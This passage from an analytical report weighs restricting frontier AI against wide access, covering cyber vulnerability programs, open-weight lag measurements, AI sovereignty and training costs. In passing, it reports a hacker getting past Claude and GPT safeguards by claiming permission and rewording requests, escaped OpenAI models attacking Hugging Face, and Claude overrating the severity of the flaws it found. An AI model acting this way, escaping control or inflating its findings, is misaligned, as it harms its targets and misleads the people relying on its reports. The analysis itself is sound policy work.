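Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports were duplicates or mistakes and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic had about 32,000 more candidate flaws it had not yet reported, mostly because people have to check them first. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

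Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since September. He used Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which is less complete than its totals. Garrity's earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), noted that Anthropic's total for September was 421. Going by Anthropic's totals, maintainers patched 208 more flaws in the two months, not 15. Garrity is right that the ledger and the totals don't match.

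Garrity has better evidence that many of the findings mattered less than Anthropic suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers agreed on that level for only 51.3%. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the purpose of Anthropic's project.

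A patch works only once people install it. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* cites Moody's figures showing that, in any given month, nearly 40% of organisations had gone more than 45 days without fixing at least one flaw that criminals were already known to be using. Attackers can be much quicker. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher who saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed.

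The first partners included few organisations in power, water or healthcare. In June Anthropic added about 150 more partners from over 15 countries, partly to cover those industries. It chose mainly organisations whose software many others rely on. This makes sense because one repair to such software can protect millions of people. Still, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, and that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

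In August the company found a way to help more defenders without giving them the model. Security products now run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch or an alert, so a criminal can't ask them to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in Claude credits to secure open-source software, but credits don't pay a maintainer's wages. The company's free scanning service is for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). The most overburdened maintainers are therefore the least likely to benefit.

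OpenAI started a similar scheme called Patch the Planet in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, and Z.ai gave selected partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. All these schemes give defenders an advantage only while attackers lack access to the model, so even the most practical form of resilience needs some temporary nonproliferation.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, an intelligence alliance known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) asks business leaders to do five things:

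- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- limit who can reach critical systems
- rehearse their response to a breach

The agencies acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

Uren takes the warning to mean that the five governments no longer believe they can keep offensive AI away from criminals. His reading goes further than the statement, which doesn't mention open weights or restrictions on access. And one of the five governments had just restricted Mythos. The statement also sets no deadlines and provides no funding, so a small water company that couldn't afford these measures in May still couldn't afford them in July.

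Uren's own evidence against relying on restrictions is stronger. A hacker with little apparent skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies by telling the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around these objections by rewording his requests. Honest security testers ask for the same things, so the request alone often doesn't show whether a model is helping a criminal.

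### Harms with no adequate defence

Software can get a patch in weeks, but protection against an engineered virus may take years. If a country needs three years to prepare vaccines, air filtration and protective equipment, and a dangerous capability spreads five months after it first appears, the country is exposed for 31 months. Doubling that lag still leaves it exposed for 26. Remedies also do little good after mass deaths. This is the strongest reason to keep some capabilities scarce for as long as possible, even when doing so has serious drawbacks.

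Kapoor and Narayanan reply that someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so society can intervene at those points now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, society would have to rely mainly on avoidance, because defence and remedy are too slow or too weak. But DNA screening is itself a chokepoint, so the choice in biology is partly between chokepoints, and the contrast between one brittle barrier and many distributed defences is less clear than in software.

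Toner says her argument doesn't apply to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience with dangerous people using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. Their remedies include removing harmful AI systems from important posts, which works only while people still have the power to do so.

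### Institutions that adapt last

Organisations with money and skilled staff tend to adapt first. A bank can buy a new security product within weeks, while a school district may have no one who can install it. Criminals who find banks harder to rob may turn to schools, so early progress could leave the slowest institutions worse off than before. Poorer countries face the same problem on a larger scale.

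Nouri would give small utilities, schools and local governments tested tools, instructions for using them and public support. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted security testing to the same kinds of institutions, and pay outside experts who find flaws in their systems. Fixing flaws at the supplier would often be cheaper, since one company's automatic update can protect thousands of customers who have no security staff. Updates don't help with equipment that its maker no longer supports, so someone has to pay to replace it.

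### Repairs that fall behind

The experts Axios consulted expected a gap of two to three years between attackers automating their work and defenders seeing the benefits of AI. New capabilities will keep arriving during that time. Suppose one arrives every six months and reveals a new batch of flaws. If the same staff need nine months to repair each batch and the lag is again five months, the first batch leaves four months of exposure. Work on the second batch starts three months late, so it leaves seven months, and the third leaves ten.

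Lengthening the lag by two months reduces those figures to two, five and eight months, but exposure still grows with every batch. Cutting the repair time to six months holds exposure at one month for each batch. Over several batches, faster repair therefore helps much more than a longer lag, although the two looked about equally good for a single capability. A longer lag helps most if defenders use it to make the next repair faster.

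Toner concedes that several new threats arriving together could overwhelm this strategy. Its prospects depend on whether AI speeds up repair as much as it has sped up the search for flaws. Many Glasswing partners already have Mythos write patches, but Anthropic's security product still requires a person to approve each one. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had enough people to review only about 6,000.

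## The case for wide access as a check on power

Anthropic chose the 200 or so organisations that could use Mythos to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The choice may have been sensible, but it let one company decide whose systems got protected first. Advocates of wide access fear that kind of power more than most misuse. They see copying as a safeguard because it is hard to dominate someone who has the same capability.

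Advocates of wide access make four claims: many holders of AI check one another, outsiders can inspect and improve open models, defenders need the same tools as attackers, and countries and firms need systems that no one else can switch off. Each claim may hold even if the others fail. For instance, a hospital may need a model that keeps working, whether or not a thousand rival holders would be stable.

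### The fear of a monopoly

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin warns that AI could remove a check on rulers, who have always needed other people to carry out their orders. People sometimes refuse, but an army of robots would not. He notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar automation would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control an entire country. Opponents of past empires could regroup in places the ruler had no time to watch, but AI surveillance might leave no such places, and the regime could then last forever.

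Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media asking whether people would rather have one body monopolise highly advanced AI for ten years or have everyone wait ten years for it. In all nine, a majority chose the delay, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls didn't offer wide release as an option, so they show that respondents disliked monopoly but not that they preferred wide release.

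### The July 2026 letter

The technology industry made a more commercial version of the case in an open letter on 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that about 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed it, while Anthropic published its own position instead.

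The full text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks American policymakers to do four things:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to compute
- pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and deal with unlawful extraction through narrower legal and commercial rules

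The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They never mention biological weapons, where the argument about defenders is weakest.

Many of the signatories would profit from what they ask for. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that wider use of open models would increase sales of Nvidia's chips, and public money for compute would probably go largely to companies that sell chips or cloud services. The other side has financial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that cheap open models could reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic as both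 prepare to go public. OpenAI signed anyway, so a company's business model doesn't fully predict its position, although signing requires little of a company.

### Whether many holders check one another

Open weights give everyone the same model, but how much they can run it depends on how many chips they have. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 common chips. At that rate, a company with 100,000 of them could run about 3,000 copies of the model, while a university with 32 could run one. If AI systems do most of the useful work, that is roughly the difference between a large firm and a single employee. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) makes the same point about compute and adds that developers still decide what to release, when and on what terms. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an argument by Widder and colleagues that openness alone does not reduce the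 concentration of power.

Wide access to AI models limits market power, because a company cannot charge monopoly prices for a model when customers can run a free one that is nearly as good. It is a much weaker check on a government with a secret model and a hundred times the computing capacity of anyone else.

Buterin himself doubts that a balance among many AIs would last, and calls it "an inherently unstable equilibrium". His evidence comes from Ethereum, whose community tries to stop any one program from running more than half the network. The leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% of the network to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce its share. Many markets drift towards monopoly without such work. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead faster than anyone could respond.

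Even a stable balance may not protect against an irreversible act. Rivals restrain each other mostly through the threat of retaliation, which requires them to know who attacked and to survive the attack. Buterin notes that someone could release an engineered virus without anyone being able to tell who made it.

Wide access makes domination by a single holder less likely but a catastrophe more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lone holder of a capability has a 10% chance each year of using it to dominate everyone else, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the number of holders. Suppose also that each holder independently has some small chance of causing a catastrophe.

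| Holders | Yearly risk of domination | Yearly risk of catastrophe, at 0.1% per holder | Yearly risk of catastrophe, at one in a million per holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 0.1% |

Ten holders are much safer than one or a thousand if each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but a thousand are safer than ten if the chance is one in a million. The argument for mutual checks therefore supports wide access to capabilities that let a single holder do only limited damage, but not to help with making a pandemic virus. The table overstates the safety of wide access, because a thousand holders with very unequal computing power would restrain the largest one less well than a thousand equal holders would.

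### What outsiders can inspect

The letter compares open weights to open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in open-source code can read the faulty line and publish a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way because they are trillions of numbers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds in *A view from DC* that the missing training data and training logic are arguably the real source code.

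Outsiders can still learn a lot from an open model because they can test it for as long as they like without the developer's permission, alter it, and study what happens inside it. Much of the research on tamper-resistant safeguards would be impossible without weights to attack. The developer of a closed model can limit what outsiders try and replace the model halfway through a study. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that this scrutiny can make open systems a foundation for more secure ones.

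But faults can go unrepaired after they are found. Open-source maintainers are already far behind on fixing the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, and people who have downloaded a model don't have to install a corrected one. Inspection is a strong argument for giving researchers the weights of powerful models, as Özcan and colleagues' tier for vetted downloads would, but a weaker argument for giving them to everybody.

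*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) offers a better reason for public release. It warns that restrictions alone may reduce the visibility of AI use more than they reduce the risk. If a ban pushed developers to share models privately, regulators would know less about what criminals had, and independent researchers would have no models to test.

### Defenders whom the safeguards lock out

The best evidence that defenders need open models comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which later turned out to be OpenAI's escaped models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried closed models over the internet, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish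 an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. No stolen passwords or attack data left the company during the analysis.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, concludes that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself against an attack by American models.

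Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it signed the July letter, but it drew a modest lesson from its experience. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Developers of closed models could also use identity checks to relax the filters for known defenders. That would have helped Hugging Face only if a developer had approved it beforehand, and Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.

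The incident is also weaker evidence for releasing the very best models than it seems. Hugging Face needed a good model that would carry out its requests, and GLM-5.2 was good enough, though it was only roughly as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

### Systems that nobody can switch off

The US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, which strengthened many governments' existing demand for "AI sovereignty". *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about critical AI. Governments want to keep essential services running in a crisis, keep more of the economic gains at home, have models that suit their languages and laws, and influence international rules.

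Catastrophic misuse hardly features in these debates. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a June workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, finds that foreign observers saw the cut-off mainly as proof that Washington holds a "kill switch" and worried less about the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order. An American official who offers safety rules to such governments is therefore addressing a concern that few of them have raised.

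Open weights give these governments part of what they want. A ministry that has a copy of a model and enough chips can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Companies get the same assurance, and some also have practical reasons to run models locally. A rescue drone, for example, has to act without waiting for a distant server and keep working when its connection fails.

However, the assurance covers only the model. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can be self-sufficient in minerals, energy, chips, networks, data and models at once. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means identifying the suppliers a country relies on and spreading the risk among several. The institutions behind their report receive donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if countries became self-sufficient. But readers don't have to trust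 those institutions to accept the conclusion, because very few firms anywhere can make advanced chips.

A downloaded model also becomes outdated, which matters little for translating tax forms but a great deal for stopping hackers who have newer models. The Stanford memo suggests that countries may accept "good enough" models for most purposes but still want guaranteed access to frontier models for a few. They could bargain for that access with minerals, cheap energy or valuable data, although a threat to withhold these may work only once, because the buyer will find another supplier. Middle powers could also pool their purchasing power behind a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware. According to the memo, such a coalition would probably be hard to hold together, particularly if Washington offers its members separate deals.

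### China's offer and the Chengdu Statement

For now, a country that wants a strong open model will often choose a Chinese one. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping presented this as a public service, called for openness, and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, had just agreed to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

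China has its own reasons for releasing open weights. Zweifel-Keegan argues that it can't afford the compute to serve the world from its own data centres, and that open weights pass this cost to users. Foreign developers then build tools around Chinese models and improve them for free. He questions how much autonomy the recipients will gain, since they may become tied to Chinese designs and hardware requirements.

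Still, relying on a downloaded Chinese model is different from relying on an American subscription, because China can't switch off the copy. The risks are that the developer has hidden a backdoor in it, which Sherman considers a real possibility, and that the next version never comes. China might stop the releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's call for openness came with a demand to "ensure security and controllability", and thinks Beijing has not settled how to balance the two. American pressure might also end the releases. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as squeezed by new US rules and by American companies' action against distillation. As of mid-October, the United States was restricting government purchases of Chinese models but had not banned the models themselves,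 according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

The United States and China have both endorsed open-source AI on paper. Ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July, and their Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026) encourages members to support open-source models "that employ strong security assurance". Sun (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, reports that all 21 members signed, including the United States and China, and calls the statement an affirmative commitment. But the ministers only "encourage" support while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property, and they acknowledge that members have different policies. They don't define open source or mention frontier models. A government could ban the release of a dangerous model without contradicting the statement.

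### Defence without a central authority

Buterin's own proposal, which he calls d/acc, starts from the objection that wide access arms attackers too. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He would ask of any technology whether it helps people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them, and whether it does so without handing power to a central authority. His model is Switzerland, which has survived with a weak central government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

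In biology, the test favours air filters, cheap virus detectors and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. In computing, it favours hardened operating systems and cryptography that lets someone prove they are a citizen without revealing which one. For disputes over what is true, Buterin likes Community Notes, the system on X that displays corrections only when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. He admits that some technologies are hard to classify.

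*d/acc* (2025) explains why wide access to technology, a focus on defence and continued growth should go together. Spreading technology without favouring defence may avoid a dictatorship for a while, but it leaves people at constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking over as everybody's protector. Building defences under central control requires people to trust the centre, which is often a source of danger itself. A society that tries to stand still gives up the benefits of growth and falls behind anyone who cheats by continuing to advance.

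So d/acc is not a case for publishing every model. In 2023 Buterin asked whether the public might accept a ban on the most advanced AI research, combined with compulsory openness for everything less advanced. Such a ban would deny the dangerous capability to companies and governments as well as to terrorists, which none of the usual proposals to keep AI scarce would do.

The objection he takes most seriously is that defences may need decades while superintelligence may be only years away. He would first impose legal liability for harm, mainly on users of AI but also on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, so that everyone has a reason to secure their systems. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed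 an authorisation every week.

Three bodies that could halt most of the world's AI would be a central authority by any ordinary standard. Buterin answers that a signature would authorise either every chip or none, so the signatories couldn't use it to favour an ally or exempt an army. He also regards the scheme as a stopgap, because he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years.

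## How long a frontier capability stays exclusive

Keeping a dangerous capability scarce can be a lasting policy if only its first developers have it for years, but mainly provides time for other measures if they have it to themselves for only months. Researchers usually measure this period by the lag between a closed model and the first open-weight model that matches it, since publishing the weights makes the capability available to everyone. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months.

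### The measurements

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it used the index to measure how long the best open-weight models took to match the best closed ones. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded to three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model of its time.

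In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag differently. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To allow for noise in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months on this generous rule, and six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5), although the margins of error overlap.

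The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tests models on long attacks against simulated company networks. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. In its internal tests, open models from January to September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

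Epoch also has a cybersecurity version of its index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in October 2026 with a score of 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), a lag of six to seven months. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it counts the days from when a closed model with at least the same score first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

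The longest estimated lag between closed and open models comes from *how far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks. The post sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first passed each threshold to when an open model did. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

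| What the estimate measures | Lag | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, October 2025 | 3.5 months | Average since January 2023 |
| Epoch's general index, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | Average since January 2026 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months | GLM-5.2's release, June 2026 |
| AISI's simulated networks | Nearly 7 months | GLM-5.2's release, June 2026 |
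| Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2 months, rising to 3 | 4 November and 3 December 2026 |
| 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) | Spring or later, 2026 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between estimates depends on when researchers measure the lag. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, then drops suddenly. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. If no other open model overtook it on that index, it was 195 days behind just before K3.1 Pro replaced it 100 days later and cut the lag to 64 days. The average lag over those 100 days would be about 145 days, even though the two models were only 95 and 64 days behind at release.

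Epoch's October cyber figure also includes this waiting time, because GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about a month or more. The model's lag at release was therefore shorter than six or seven months, which is closer to AISI's figures.

This makes trends hard to interpret. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025, while the LessWrong post found that the general gap had grown since DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of a trend because Epoch changed its method and the new figure lies well within the interval around the old one. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between good models once they all score near the maximum. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* therefore divides the history into eras instead of using one fixed set of tests.

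### What benchmarks miss

The gap between public and private tests suggests that open-weight developers train their models to do well on public benchmarks, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Some of the gap may also arise because testers who want to keep their questions private often avoid the developer's own service and run open models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. Still, the LessWrong post suggests that the lag on real work is probably longer than on any benchmark, since companies with many business customers learn more about what those customers need.

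Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, where the closed models did best. The test used a small sample of tasks from one employer and did not measure how many months behind the open models were.

For misuse, a single ability can matter more than the average. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without help. By September, they judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, although it still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. Both findings can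 be right, because a model can acquire a particular dangerous skill before it matches another model on everything else.

None of these measurements covers biological weapons, where a delay would be most valuable. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind in biology with possible military uses, which is some evidence, but only about one model. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

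People also need hardware to run an open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. So a capability can reach anyone willing to rent a large machine several months before it reaches people using their own computers at home.

### Models that nobody outside can use

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available to testers, and usually to the public. The developer has often had the capability for longer. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Measuring from the announcement instead of the release would add almost four months to the lag, and OpenAI must have had the model for some time before then.

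Open-weight developers also hold back their models' weights for a while, but recently for less time. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

If the leading companies held more models back, the published lag could shrink while the real lag grew. For example, if a company stopped releasing its best model while open models improved steadily, an index of public models would show no progress at the frontier, and the open models would appear to catch up.

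Researchers can measure how long open models took to match GPT-5, but nobody yet knows how long they will take to match today's best model. AISI noted in July that its figures could not predict when an open model would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. On Epoch's cyber index, no open model had matched either model by mid-October, about six months after their release.

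### What cheaper training does

As Toner noted, any given ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this spreads capabilities without necessarily helping small developers catch up. Their model has two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *f_h(i)* arithmetic operations at current hardware prices. Training turns those operations into a level of performance:

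*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

Better hardware improves *f_h* and better algorithms improve *f_a*. Each has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which benefits the richest developers too. If everyone gets the same improvements, poorer developers reach capabilities that were once exclusive while the richest move on to new ones.

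The largest investors may even pull further ahead. Pilz and colleagues note that they have increased their spending faster than others and sometimes keep their best methods secret. The compute used for the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010.

According to the paper, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut costs by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year. The price of training one standard image classifier fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Language models may differ, but a threefold yearly fall is a reasonable assumption for an illustration.

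If a model costs *C* to train today, a developer has a budget *B*, and costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the developer can afford to reproduce the model after *t* years:

*t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)*

For a $1 billion model, a $10 million budget and a threefold yearly fall, *t* is ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

| Budget for reproducing a $1 billion model | Costs halve each year | Costs fall threefold | Costs fall tenfold |
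|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 year | 8 months | 4 months |
| $100 million | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

A leader that keeps spending $1 billion would by then have the equivalent of 100 times the compute it used for the original model. If the leader doubles its spending on the next model, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait about eight months longer to reproduce that model.

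A January 2026 research brief from MIT IDE is more optimistic about small developers. It argues that each additional dollar of compute improves a model less, so cheap "meek" models will approach the performance of the best ones. Pilz and colleagues accept that this happens where a task has a ceiling. For example, a model that reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy has little room to improve. Hacking may not have such a ceiling, because defenders improve too and a small advantage can decide the contest. Toner argues that terrorists need only one ability, however far ahead the leading developers are.

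### Who closes the gap

If training costs fall threefold a year, a developer relying only on that decline would need about 70% of the original budget to reproduce a model four months later. Actual followers seem to need much less. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, and the difference between their scores was within the margin of error. Falling costs alone would have taken over two years to make up an elevenfold difference in training compute.

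Followers must therefore save money in other ways, such as copying published methods and skipping experiments that the leader had to pay for. Distillation may save them more, though nobody outside these companies knows how much. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, October 2026) described two quiet months for Chinese models after American companies tightened their defences against distillation. Some people took this as proof that Chinese developers depended on distillation. Moonshot then launched K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the defences had not stopped progress, though they may have slowed it.

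The final training run can be cheap. Kimi K2.5's took about four million chip-hours, assuming a common AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $8 million. This figure leaves out failed experiments, data preparation and the salaries of people who know how to train such a model, so $8 million would not be enough for a small company to reach the frontier. The leading open-weight models in Epoch's figures come from a handful of companies with those resources, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

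Small groups can get a frontier capability within months because well-funded companies that trail the leading developers publish their models' weights. Training a frontier model on their own would probably take these groups years. A policy that makes training more expensive will do little to stop them as long as one capable company keeps publishing its weights.

### Training across many sites

Small groups might overcome the cost barrier by pooling their chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to train a model in several places at once. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people contribute computing power over the internet without a central coordinator.

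Chips training a model normally have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. With the newer methods, each site gets a full copy of the model and a share of the training data, and trains alone for a while before the results are combined. This can cut communication up to 500-fold. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model, synchronised every 38 minutes over the ordinary internet.

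By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters this way, with chips on different continents. These models did worse on benchmarks than conventionally trained models of similar size. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, and a site that must hold a full copy of a model that large needs dozens of expensive chips just to take part. Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether similar savings are possible when a single copy is split across sites.

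Pooling hardware also doesn't reduce the amount of computation that training takes. Volunteers can assemble a lot of it, as they did for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins and had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. But most home computers lack the memory and connections that AI training needs. Large companies can also adopt any useful new method, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to keep their lead.

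On this evidence, decentralised training is unlikely to shorten the lag much in the near future. It would matter more if the well-funded companies stopped publishing weights, because volunteers could then keep releasing open models, though weaker ones. It could also make rules harder to enforce. A developer might divide a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough computation to have to report it, and a fully decentralised network would have no operator that a government could order to stop.

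### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

The lag would grow fastest if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been nearly twice as long. Even then, several Chinese companies would have had the more advanced capability, so it would have been scarcer but not exclusive to the United States.

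Leaders could also pull ahead by using resources that followers lack. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. A company whose model runs on other people's machines gets little such feedback and often no revenue. Chips are another possible advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The lag has so far been a matter of months even with this sevenfold difference, but the difference may matter more if the cost of competing keeps rising.

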